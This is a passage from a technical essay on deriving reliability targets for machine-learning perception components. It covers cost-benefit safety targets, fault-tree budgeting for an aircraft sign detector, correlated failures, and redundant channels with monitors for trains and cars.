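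Their work is the basis for a minimum in ISO's *General principles on reliability for structures* (2015), also known as ISO 2394. It uses the marginal lifesaving costs principle: society should keep paying for more safety as long as saving one more life costs no more than society is willing to pay. Let $x$ be the amount of safety built in, $C_1$ the cost of one more unit of it, and $N_F$ the expected number of deaths per failure. A design is acceptable if

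$$-\frac{dP_f}{dx}\le\frac{C_1(\gamma_s+\omega)}{\text{SWTP}\cdot N_F}.$$

The left side is how much one more unit of safety would lower the yearly failure probability. SWTP is the societal willingness to pay to save one life, $\gamma_s$ is society's discount rate, and $\omega$ is the yearly rate at which structures become obsolete and need replacing.

In the simplest case above, the left side is just $p$ and $C_1$ is $a$. Suppose a failure would kill 20 people, society would pay €3 million per life, the discount rate is 3% and obsolescence is negligible. The highest acceptable probability is then

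$$\frac{€1\text{ million}\times0.03}{€3\text{ million}\times20}=\frac{1}{2{,}000}.$$

A company that loses only €30 million per failure and discounts at 10% would have chosen a failure probability of 1 in 300, so it has to do better to meet the minimum. If it had to bear €300 million per failure and discounted at 3%, it would choose 1 in 10,000, which is stricter than the minimum. *Determining Target Reliability Index of Structures Based on Cost Optimization* (Liu, Yang and Frangopol, 2021) recommends leaving deaths out of the cost calculation, setting a separate limit for them, and using whichever result is stricter.

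Where might a figure like €3 million come from? One source is people's own choices about risk, as OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* describes. If each of 100,000 people would pay €30 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay €3 million to prevent one expected death. ISO 2394 relies on the life quality index, which combines income per person $G$ and life expectancy $E$:

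$$L=G^{q}E.$$

The exponent $q$ reflects how people trade income against free time, and analysts estimate it from working hours and earnings. A safety measure is worth its cost if the gain in life expectancy at least makes up for the lost income, which means the cost per person is at most $(G/q)\,(\Delta E/E)$. For Russia's Sverdlovsk region, with an income of $9,645 per person and $q$ of about 0.19, Bushinskaya and Timashev calculate a willingness to pay of $732,000 per life at a 3% discount rate and $536,000 at 6%.

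The amounts are much higher for rich countries. Köhler's figures from ISO 2394, in purchasing-power dollars, are $2.8 million for the United States and $48,000 for Mali. If safety cost the same in both countries, the minimum would be 59 times looser in Mali. Köhler stresses that these amounts describe what a society can afford, not the value of a person. But a company selling the same braking system in both countries would struggle to defend such different minimums.

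ISO 2394's minimum targets are $10^{-3}$ per year where saving lives is expensive, $10^{-4}$ where it is moderately expensive and $10^{-5}$ where it is cheap. ISO (2015) puts the criterion in an informative annex, so it is guidance and not a requirement.

In practice, the minimum acceptable reliability is often close to the economic optimum or lower. In *Target reliability indices for existing quay walls*, Roubos, Allaix and colleagues (2019) calculated an optimal reliability index of 3.4 for a new wall's first year and a minimum of 3.3, assuming one death per failure. In *Economically Optimum Structural Design*, Holicky, Diamantidis and Sykora studied the roof of an open stadium for 4,000 spectators. They expected fewer than two deaths per collapse, because the roof would collapse under snow in winter, when the stadium is usually almost empty. The optimal index was 4.3 to 4.6, well above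 the ISO minimum of 3.7.

Their estimates of the failure cost ranged from €0.6 million to €7.5 million, and they concluded that this uncertainty hardly affects the optimal reliability index. But even a small increase in the index, from 4.3 to 4.6, cuts the failure probability by a factor of four. Timing also makes a pedestrian detector's misses more dangerous, because each one happens when someone is in front of the car.

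### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires companies to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and it applies this test to individual measures. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, quotes the Court of Appeal's 1949 definition. Under that definition, a company weighs the risk a measure would avert against the money, time and trouble it would take, and may reject the measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

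HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating this risk would be worth £9,283 over 25 years, at 2003 values of about £1.3 million per death. The company might still have to spend about £93,000, because costs can be up to ten times the benefits before they count as grossly disproportionate. HSE has no fixed formula for this multiple, but its rules of thumb are up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

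With a disproportion factor $D$, the stopping point in the simplest case becomes $ar/(DH)$ if $H$ is entirely harm to people. A factor of 10 would move the target from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$, the same change as a tenfold fall in the cost of safety. ALARP is therefore stricter than the cost optimum by design. It also still applies after a company has met its numerical target if another affordable measure remains. HSE does not accept cost-benefit analysis as an excuse for ignoring good practice or running an intolerable risk, but considers it more useful where good practice does not yet exist.

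### Applying the method to machine learning

Nothing in the formula is specific to concrete or steel, so a designer could try it on a machine-learning component. (The figures in the following examples are invented.)

The cost curve is the first difficulty. Van Dantzig had water-level records going back to 1888, whereas a company developing a pedestrian detector may not know what it would cost to halve the number of misses. Even the shape of the curve may differ. If the main expense is testing, and the number of tests needed grows in proportion to $1/p$, the cost of safety is $c/p$ for some constant $c$, and the best target becomes

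$$p^*=\sqrt{\frac{cr}{H}}.$$

With $c$ = €100 and the earlier values of $r$ and $H$, the target is again $10^{-4}$. But making tests ten times cheaper now tightens it only about threefold, to $3.2\times10^{-5}$. On the original curve, a target ten times too lax wastes €6.7 million and one ten times too strict wastes €1.4 million, so there is good reason to err on the strict side. On the testing curve, either error wastes €8.1 million.

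Van Dantzig handled uncertain figures by looking for a dike height that would be adequate under the worst realistic assumptions. Using the worst value for every figure gave 6.73 metres, which he considered too pessimistic, and he settled on about 6 metres. For a detector, the cautious choice is a low $a$, a low $r$ and a high $H$. If each is uncertain by a factor of two, the cautious target is eight times stricter than the one based on central estimates.

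Retraining, by contrast, raises the target failure probability. When a product needs replacing at a yearly rate $\omega$, Köhler's fuller formula in effect replaces $r$ with $r+\omega$. A building that lasts 50 years has an $\omega$ of 2%. If a company replaced its network every year and had to repeat all its safety work, $\omega$ would be 100%, and the best target in the first example would rise from $10^{-4}$ to $3.4\times10^{-3}$. Pedestrians would probably not accept more collisions because a company retrains often, so there is reason to set a minimum level of safety that doesn't depend on the release schedule, and to find ways of reusing evidence from one version to the next. If only a tenth of the work had to be repeated, the target would be $4.3\times10^{-4}$.

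Fleet size matters even more. A company pays once to improve a detector and can install the improvement in all $N$ of its cars, so the best yearly failure probability per car is $ar/(NH)$. Suppose $a$ is €1 million, $r$ is 3% and each failure costs €3 million. The optimum is then 1 in 100 for a single car and 1 in 10 million for each car in a fleet of 100,000, which gives 0.01 expected failures a year across the whole fleet in both cases. An extra radar has to be bought for every car, so its optimum doesn't depend on fleet size. If €300 of hardware per car cuts failures by a factor of $e$, the optimum is $3\times10^{-6}$.

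A growing fleet therefore needs a target that tightens over time. Eijgenraam's *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* made a similar correction to van Dantzig's work. As the economy behind a dike grows, a fixed flood probability is no longer optimal, and the standard should control the expected yearly loss instead. By the same logic, the failure probability per car should halve when the number of cars doubles.

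Failures across a fleet can also happen at about the same time. Thousands of cars running the same network may all drive in snow for the first time in the same week, or receive the same faulty update. The formula treats 100 deaths in a week the same as 100 deaths over a decade, unless $H$ includes the extra cost of withdrawing the fleet and losing public trust. TU Delft mentions a later version of the dike model that gives large losses extra weight by squaring them.

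Finally, the people who save money may not be the people at risk. Taxpayers who wanted cheaper dikes often lived behind them, but with an automatic brake, the manufacturer and the car's buyer save money while pedestrians bear much of the risk. A minimum based on society's willingness to pay corrects for a company that ignores other people's deaths, but it limits only the total risk, not how that risk is spread. Since 2017, the standards for most Dutch flood defences have combined a cost-benefit balance with a limit of 1 in 100,000 on each person's yearly chance of dying in a flood (Westerhof, 2019). HSE (2025) likewise tells assessors to consider hypothetical people at greatest risk, including those outside the site.

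Suppose a regulator applied the Dutch limit to an automatic brake, and one in five pedestrians died when the brake failed to detect them. The brake could fail at most once in 2,000 demands for someone who steps in front of such a car once in ten years, and at most once in 40,000 for a school crossing guard who needs it twice a year. Both targets would apply no matter how much money the manufacturer would save with a looser one.

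## Dividing a system target among components

A target applies to a whole system, but different teams and suppliers build the parts, and each needs a limit to design to. Engineers work out these limits with a fault tree. The failure they want to prevent goes at the top, the events that could cause it go below, and the causes of those events go below them, down to failures of single parts.

### Gates and budgets

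Gates connect the levels of the tree. Under an OR gate, any one of the lower events is enough to cause the higher one. If the lower events are independent and have probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the probability of the higher event is

$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)\;\le\;p_1+p_2+\cdots+p_n.$$

For small probabilities the two sides are almost equal. The sum is an upper limit even if the events depend on one another, so designers can assign budgets that add up to the target, as long as the tree includes every cause.

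Under an AND gate, the event above occurs only if all the lower events happen together. If the lower events are independent, their probabilities multiply. For example, if a pilot overlooks one no-entry sign in 1,000 and an automatic alert independently misses one in 5,000, both would miss the same sign one time in five million. But low sun could dazzle both the pilot and the camera, which would make the failures dependent. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) gives the general rule, which is to multiply the probability of the first failure by the probability of the second *given the first*.

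Under an OR gate, the designer can choose how to share out the budget. Suppose that cutting the failure probability of component $i$ by a factor of $e$ always costs $a_i$, as in van Dantzig's dike calculation. The cheapest way to meet a total of $T$ is then to give each component a share in proportion to this cost:

$$p_i=T\,\frac{a_i}{a_1+\cdots+a_n}.$$

If a factor of $e$ costs €900,000 for a neural network and €100,000 for a warning display, the network should get nine tenths of the budget. For a total of $10^{-3}$, this division costs €7.2 million and equal shares cost €7.6 million. (The prices are invented.)

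### From an aircraft alert to a single image

Pai traces a target down to a single camera image, using the example of an alert that warns pilots when they taxi towards an area closed to them. A camera films the view ahead, a neural network looks for no-entry signs in each image, and a simple program uses several images to decide whether there really is a sign. A controller then sends the alert to the cockpit.

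Pilots remain responsible for spotting the signs, so a malfunction of the alert counts as minor, with a limit of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. The requirements depend on how the detector is used as well as on its technology. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a similar detector and notes that it could need one of the two highest assurance levels if it helped to steer an autonomous aircraft.

In Pai's fault tree, the alert can malfunction if the warning display, the controller or other hardware fails, or if the machine-learning component gives a wrong answer. The tree corrects an earlier one in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. But an alert can also be missing when every device works, because the network has overlooked the sign.

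The machine-learning component's budget is $4\times10^{-4}$ per flight. An average flight lasts four hours, so this is $10^{-4}$ per hour, a tenth of the limit for the whole alert. An aircraft meets two no-entry signs per flight on average, so each sign gets half the budget, $2\times10^{-4}$. Pai states this as a limit per taxi operation, which is consistent if the aircraft passes one sign before take-off and one after landing.

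The analysis assumes a working camera, error-free data transmission and no objects that look like a no-entry sign. Each assumption is in effect a branch of the fault tree with an allowed failure probability of zero, so an assessor has to support it with other evidence or allocate it part of the system's target.

The network has several chances to recognise each sign. It has to recognise a sign up to 85 metres away while the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second. The pilot needs 3 seconds to react, during which the aircraft covers 46 metres, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20 metres. That leaves 19 metres, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds, enough time for 12 images at about ten a second.

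The component reports a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore overlooks the sign only if the network misses it in 7 or more. If every image has the same miss probability $p$ and the misses are independent, their number follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(\text{sign missed})=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

Here $\binom{12}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose which $i$ images are misses. For $p=0.1$, the probability of exactly seven misses is $4.7\times10^{-5}$ and that of exactly eight is $0.3\times10^{-5}$, while higher numbers add almost nothing. The total is $5.0\times10^{-5}$, a quarter of the limit. A component can miss only one sign in 20,000 even though its network misses one image in ten, because the component misses a sign only when the network misses at least seven of the 12 images.

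The component would just reach its limit at a miss rate of 0.124, and Pai requires 0.1 to leave a margin. Dmitriev and colleagues had used a Poisson approximation and accepted a miss rate of 0.19 with a rule of five detections. For that combination, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of $4.0\times10^{-4}$ per sign, twice the limit.

The choice of rule has a large effect. The table gives the highest miss rate that meets the limit under several rules, again assuming independence. It also gives the chance of a false alarm from 12 images without a sign, if the network wrongly detects a sign in 5% of such images (an invented rate).

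| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest acceptable miss rate per image | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.002% | almost zero |
| 9 | 2.6% | 4 in 10 billion |
| 6 | 12.4% | 1 in 90,000 |
| 3 | 30% | 2% |
| 1 | 49% | 46% |

Pai leaves false detections to future work and concedes that the requirements are too optimistic without them.

Assuming that misses are independent from image to image also makes very strict targets look easy to meet. If a missed sign were a hazardous failure, the limit might be 10,000 times lower, at $2\times10^{-8}$. Under the same six-of-12 rule, a miss rate of 3.1% per image would be enough, so the network would have to be only four times better. Such a large gain from a small improvement is a good reason to examine the independence assumption.

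### The number of test images

Testers can only measure the miss rate on a limited set of images, so the measured rate $\hat p$ will differ somewhat from the true rate $p$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large difference. If each of $n$ independent images scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection, then

$$P(|\hat p-p|>\varepsilon)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Let $\delta$ be the chance of a misleading result that the testers will accept. Setting the right side to at most $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

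$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The required miss rate of 0.1 is 0.024 below the highest tolerable one. Pai uses half of this gap as the tolerance, so $\varepsilon=0.012$, and sets $\delta$ to 0.001:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 2000}{2\times0.012^2}=\frac{7.6009}{0.000288}\approx26{,}392.02.$$

Rounding up gives 26,393 images. If the network misses at most 10% of them, the testers can be 99.9% confident that its true miss rate is no higher than 11.2%. At that rate the component would miss about one sign in 10,000, which is half the limit.

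Pai bases $\delta$ on the order of magnitude of the safety target. But $\delta$ concerns confidence in the test, not the chance of missing a sign, so a team could reasonably choose a different $\delta$ for the same target.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1, so it overestimates the number of images needed in this case. The normal approximation, which Pai suggests as an alternative, gives about 6,800. With either method, halving the tolerance quadruples the number of images.

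The images must also be independent and representative of actual use. A camera that takes ten images a second would collect 26,393 in 44 minutes, but video from one sunny morning at one airport would provide little evidence of how the component performs at other airports or in other weather.

### When images fail together

Twelve images taken within about a second show the same sign in the same light, so the network's misses are likely to cluster, as misses did in SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system.

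In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint study by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) explain why only some errors cluster. A network may fail on an image because of a quirk that changing a single pixel might remove, in which case it is no more likely to fail on the next image than on any other. But where training data were scarce or the task is harder, a network that fails on one image is more likely to fail on the next.

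*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) gives an example from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. A detector missed a car in three images in a row, probably because the car was far away and black surfaces absorbed the laser light. A tracking program that assumed independent misses at a rate of 5% would lower its estimate of the probability that the car exists from 99.9% to 11%. A program that allowed for lasting misses would still estimate 87.5%. Wrongly assuming that misses are independent can therefore cause harm on the road as well as errors in the safety calculation.

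How much difference could clustering make to the taxiway alert? Suppose that the sun is low on 1% of approaches to a no-entry sign and the network then misses half the images, while on all other approaches it misses 10%. (These figures are invented, and the calculation is not from Pai's paper.) The average miss rate is

$$0.99\times0.1+0.01\times0.5=0.104,$$

which is below the tolerable 0.124. But in low sun, the chance of at least seven misses in 12 images is 38.7%. Over all approaches, the share of missed signs is

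$$0.99\times0.00005+0.01\times0.387\approx0.0039.$$

The component misses about 0.4% of signs, which is about 20 times the limit. Putting the average miss rate of 0.104 into the binomial formula gives $6.5\times10^{-5}$, 60 times lower than the actual rate. If the network missed 9.5% of images in normal light instead of 10%, its average miss rate would meet even the stricter requirement of 0.1, but the component would still miss about 0.4% of signs.

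A statistical check for dependence could easily overlook this problem, because the correlation between two images from the same approach is only 0.017. The correlation also doesn't determine by itself how many signs the component misses. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* mentions the beta-binomial model for dependent sensor errors, in which the error rate varies smoothly from case to case. For the 12 images, with an average miss rate of 0.1, this model gives $1.8\times10^{-4}$ missed signs at a correlation of 0.01, almost the whole limit, and $2.2\times10^{-3}$ at 0.05. The low-sun network misses more signs than the model gives at 0.05, even though its correlation is only a third as high, because its misses are concentrated in a few very bad approaches. An assessor therefore needs to find out what the bad conditions are.

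Pai defends assuming independence when setting requirements by arguing that random behaviour lies between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, so requirements derived from random behaviour describe the worst tolerable behaviour. Testers must then verify all the requirements on realistic, dependent images.

That defence works only if the testers check the limit on missed signs directly, using complete approaches to a sign. The low-sun network would fail such a check, but a team that looked only at the average miss rate per image could accept the network. In the extreme case, where all 12 images of a sign succeed or fail together, a miss rate of 0.1 per image means the component misses 10% of signs, 500 times the limit. Checking a limit of $2\times10^{-4}$ directly takes well over 10,000 separate approaches, and a per-image requirement had seemed to avoid that much testing.

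### Limits per encounter and per condition

One remedy is to set limits for particular conditions as well as for whole encounters. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) treat the target for a car's object detector as a risk budget, which they divide first among hazards and then among the conditions that make objects hard to detect. For each hazard, they multiply the frequency of the dangerous situation by the probability of a dangerous series of misses and by the probability that such a series ends in a crash.

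In their example, a car is braking for a stopped car ahead. Its tracking program loses the stopped car only after that car goes undetected in nine consecutive images, and a crash becomes unavoidable only if braking is then interrupted for five more images. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed detections in an encounter of up to 55 images.

The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of images of ordinary scenes and 4.5% of images of crowded ones. To allow for chance, Salay and colleagues added a margin of error at 99% confidence, which raised these rates to 6.7% and 11%. The binomial formula then gave $1.15\times10^{-5}$ dangerous series per encounter in ordinary scenes and $2.06\times10^{-3}$ in crowded ones. Crowded scenes were only about 4% of the total but contributed almost nine tenths of the combined figure of about $10^{-4}$.

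Crowded scenes dominated the result because the researchers had only 67 test images of them, compared with 1,479 of ordinary scenes. There was no evidence that the detector performed worse in crowds. If it had missed the same 4.5% of 1,479 crowded images, the cautious estimate would have been 5.9%, and the combined figure would have fallen about ninefold. Dividing the budget by condition can therefore show where extra tests are worth their cost.

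The final result, $2.2\times10^{-7}$, is the probability of a crash per image. The detector processes ten images a second, so this comes to about 0.008 per hour of driving, or one crash in 125 hours. The result therefore can't be compared directly with the EU's example of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, even though the two numbers are close. The estimate is deliberately cautious, since it assumes a stopped car at every intersection and a crash after every series of 14 misses.

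It is not cautious enough in one respect. Salay and colleagues also assume that misses are independent, and they admit that this is wrong for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably miss it in every later image too. If the detector missed one stopped car in 10,000 in every image, those cars would add $10^{-4}$ per encounter and double the total.

A requirement can also limit how long gaps in detection last. In the simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of these gaps affected collisions far more than the overall share of successful detections did. A car with a poor detector could still avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

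Requirements of this kind need more evidence. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) examined whether a performance target for a laser-based car detector still applies under different conditions. Most comparisons were conclusive when each image counted as a separate piece of evidence, but almost none were when each recorded sequence counted as one piece. The paper recommends counting sequences unless someone has shown that the images are independent.

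For the taxiway alert, the main requirement could be to miss at most one sign in 5,000, with separate limits on the share of images in which the network misses the sign: 10% in ordinary light and 25% in low sun. If the sun is low on 1% of approaches, a network at both limits would miss $1.9\times10^{-4}$ of signs, just within the target. If improving the network is too expensive, the designers could exclude low sun from the approved operating conditions. If the network missed the sign in half of low-sun images, the alert could be in use in low sun on at most one approach in 2,600. The 25% limit assumes that images from the same low-sun approach fail independently, so testers would have to record complete approaches into the sun and count how many signs the component misses.

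## Redundancy, monitors and fallback systems

If improving a component costs too much, designers can let another component cover for it. Suppose two channels, each with its own sensor and software, look for the same obstacle, and the system fails only if both miss it. With failure probabilities of $p_1$ and $p_2$ per demand, the system fails with probability

$$P=p_1p_2+p_c.$$

The product is the AND-gate formula for independent failures. The term $p_c$ accounts for common-cause failures, in which a single cause, such as fog or the loss of a shared power supply, makes both channels fail together.

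Two channels that each fail with probability $10^{-4}$ would fail together with probability $10^{-8}$ if their failures were independent. If 1% of each channel's failures are common to both, $p_c$ is $10^{-6}$ and $P$ is approximately the same. To meet a target of $10^{-8}$, each channel would then need a failure probability of $10^{-6}$, which is still a hundred times less strict than the requirement for a single channel. A third channel with the same weakness would hardly help, because it would reduce only the probability that the channels all fail independently.

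Two channels can also fail together without sharing a fault, for the same reason that one network's misses cluster in low sun. Suppose fog affects one demand in 1,000, and each channel misses a tenth of the obstacles in fog and none otherwise. Each channel's failure probability is then $10^{-4}$. Even if their misses in fog are independent, both miss one foggy obstacle in 100, so the pair's failure probability is $10^{-5}$, a thousand times the $10^{-8}$ obtained by multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities.

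In this case $p_c$ is the covariance between the two channels' failure probabilities across all inputs. It is negative if each channel does well on the inputs where the other does badly, and the two then fail together less often than independent channels would. Designers combine cameras with radar in the hope of getting this effect.

### Programs and networks that fail together

In 1978, software engineers proposed a similar idea for programs, called N-version programming. Separate people write the same program from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority result. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that N versions cost about N times as much as one, so interest came mainly from safety-critical industries. Language models have now made programs cheap enough for people to try the method again.

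*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and then all were run on a million more. Twenty-three versions failed on fewer than one test in 1,000, including six that never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if the versions failed independently.

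In their data, an average version failed on 702 tests in a million, and an average pair failed together on 13. Adding a second version therefore cut failures about 54-fold, which is useful but far from the 1,900-fold reduction expected if versions failed independently. Pairs also differed widely. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from California failed on all of them.

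In Knight and Leveson's study, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong at limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Copying was not the obvious cause of these shared mistakes, and Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may just be harder for everyone. They caution that they studied one small problem. They conclude only that the reliability calculation must allow for dependent failures, not that multiple versions are useless.

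Neural networks can also fail together because many learn from the same public data. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), a study from the insurance industry, found substantial correlations between models' errors, particularly when the models had similar algorithms, training data or underlying foundation models.

Much of the recent evidence concerns language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of 349 models and 60% of the time in another of 71. These rates are at least about double what chance would produce. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. If detectors behave similarly, the share of common failures could grow as the channels improve, and a share measured on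 early prototypes would then be too low.

Agreement on a wrong answer is not quite what a safety engineer needs, though. Two detectors that both overlook a pedestrian have failed together, whatever else they report. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) comes closer, because it measured whether five language models got the same calculation problems right. The correlation was between about 0.38 and 0.65 for each pair over 500 problems. For two channels with the same failure probability $p$ and a correlation of $r$, the chance that both fail is

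$$p^2+r\,p(1-p).$$

If each channel fails with probability $p=10^{-4}$, a correlation of 0.01 between their failures gives a probability of about $10^{-6}$ that both fail together, the same as having 1% of failures in common. A correlation of 0.38 gives $3.8\times10^{-5}$, so the second channel would cut failures by a factor of less than three. Correlations between language models answering calculation problems may be a poor guide to correlations between cameras detecting obstacles.

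Language models agree on some wrong answers partly because the question makes the same mistake likely for all of them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates this effect from similarity between the models by using the other models to estimate how much agreement each question causes by itself. A designer choosing two detectors could use the same idea to find out whether a different network would help or whether the images are hard for any network.

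### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, assessed whether cameras could replace the driver in watching for obstacles on a freight train that runs on ordinary open track with no staff on board. The dangerous failure is a report of "no obstacle" when there is one, and its limit is $10^{-7}$ per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3. They justify this limit by noting that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

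Their design starts with a module of two channels. One uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing, and each has its own camera, processor, power supply and wiring. If either channel reports an obstacle, so does the module. Gleirscher and colleagues cite published results suggesting that neither kind of channel currently misses less than 2% of obstacles, and for their main example they assume 4%. If the misses are independent, the module's failure probability is

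$$0.04\times0.04=0.0016\text{ per demand}.$$

A demand is an obstacle or a badly degraded image, and they assume two a day. One module would therefore fail $1.3\times10^{-4}$ times per hour, more than a thousand times the limit. (The paper gives $6\times10^{-5}$, which doesn't match its own inputs.) So they add two more modules with different training and different image-recognition software. The train continues only if all three modules report a clear track, and the rate becomes

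$$\frac{2}{24}\times0.0016^3=3.4\times10^{-10}\text{ per hour},$$

about 300 times better than required. Six channels that each miss one obstacle in 25 appear to make a system that misses one in 240 million.

The system's failure rate depends heavily on whether failures are independent, both within and between modules. Suppose the two channels in each module had a correlation of 0.38, the lowest in the ORCA results, while the modules remained independent of each other. Each module would miss 1.6% of obstacles instead of 0.16%, and the system would fail $3.5\times10^{-7}$ times per hour, more than three times the limit. If instead 1% of a module's failures affected all three modules, the rate would be $1.3\times10^{-6}$ per hour, or 13 times the limit.

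Gleirscher and colleagues do consider common causes. Fog, snow and sandstorms can obscure every camera's view, but the researchers expect at least one channel to detect that its images are useless and stop the train. For the remaining misses, they propose a statistical test. Software identifies the pixels that each channel relied on for its decision, and the test checks whether the two sets are independent. If they aren't, the developers retrain or redesign the network.

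This test doesn't measure whether two channels will fail together. They may rely on different pixels and still both miss a grey boulder on grey ballast. The test could also reject a good pair, because two channels that work well should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle.

Counting joint failures would be more convincing but expensive. The limit allows the system to miss 1.2 obstacles in a million, so at most one module failure in about 1,300 may coincide with failures of both other modules. If a share $s$ of module failures coincide in this way, the chance of seeing no such case among $n$ module failures is $(1-s)^n$, which drops below 5% when $n$ is about $3/s$. The testers would need about 4,000 module failures, or 2.5 million obstacles at 0.0016 failures per obstacle. Testing the complete system directly would take as many obstacles. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification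 of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, concludes that for extremely reliable systems, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

The railway standard EN 50129 is similarly cautious and accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore use ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, which lets them include a trained network's errors in the analysis. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) extend this work in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They judge that driverless freight and metro trains can be certified on open track, but high-speed passenger trains cannot, because existing obstacle detection is reliable enough only up to 120 km/h.

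The design also makes unnecessary braking more likely, because any of the six channels can stop the train. If each channel raised one false alarm per 100 hours (a rate chosen for illustration), the train would brake unnecessarily about every 17 hours.

### Mobileye's case for testing subsystems separately

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology, makes a similar argument for cars. It has built one development car that drives with cameras alone and another that drives with only radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* proposes combining the two subsystems in one vehicle, with each building its own complete picture of the surroundings. The company says validating them separately takes tens of thousands of hours of data instead of hundreds of millions.

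If each of two subsystems makes a serious sensing error at most once in 30,000 hours, the two together should do so at most once in 30,000 × 30,000 hours, or roughly a billion, according to *Intel’s Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars*, a 2018 Ars Technica article copied on MacSurfer.

Multiplying hours by hours gives square hours, but the calculation makes sense if each hour counts as one trial and the result is the chance of both subsystems failing in the same hour. Errors that last only seconds would overlap less often, so the calculation overestimates how often both subsystems fail at once if their errors are independent. But if 1% of the camera subsystem's errors coincide with errors in the other subsystem, the car fails once in 3 million hours, 300 times as often as claimed.

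Mobileye expects the sensors' failures to be nearly independent because the sensors have different weaknesses. Metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Bad weather affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera may miss a real object while lidar reports one that isn't there. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the company's original paper, lists missed objects and false detections as separate types of sensing error, along with wrong positions and wrong interpretations. The engineer Philip Koopman praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions but found it hard to believe that the failures would be as independent as the argument requires, and said someone would have to demonstrate it. Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst, added that the software combining the subsystems can have faults of its own. If that software lost an object once in 10 million hours, the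 car would fail at least that often, however good the sensors were.

The critics are right that the claim is too strong. Different sensors probably have fewer failures in common than two cameras do, and tens of thousands of hours may be enough to test each subsystem against its own limit, but that is far too little testing to show how often both fail together. If the camera subsystem makes one error in 30,000 hours, a 90,000-hour test would produce about three camera errors to check for a simultaneous failure in the other subsystem.

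On its website, Mobileye describes separate sensors as increasing independence and still gives the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it. Its chief executive, Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shalev-Shwartz, are more careful in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, where they make independence an explicit condition of their results. They also warn against training a single network on all the sensors at once. In a simplified mathematical example, a network trained this way stays at the error rate of one sensor for a long time, whereas separately trained systems with a majority vote do much better.

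A majority vote also limits false alarms. Suppose three independent sensors each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and each report an obstacle on one clear road in 1,000:

| The car brakes if | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| any sensor reports an obstacle | 1 in a billion | 3 in 1,000 |
| at least two do | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |
| all three do | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

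Voting doesn't work for questions such as where the lane is, because three sensible answers may all differ slightly. For these, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz use a primary system that gives an answer, a guardian that checks whether the answer is valid, and a fallback that supplies another answer if it isn't. The car gets a wrong answer only if at least two of the three fail. If each fails independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the probability of a wrong answer is about $3\varepsilon^2$, the same as for a majority vote.

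### Monitors and simple controllers

The guardian is an example of a monitor, a separate component that checks for dangerous outputs or unfamiliar inputs and triggers a safe response. The monitor often switches control to a simpler program that engineers can verify completely. This simpler controller may drive slowly or just stop, but it is needed only occasionally.

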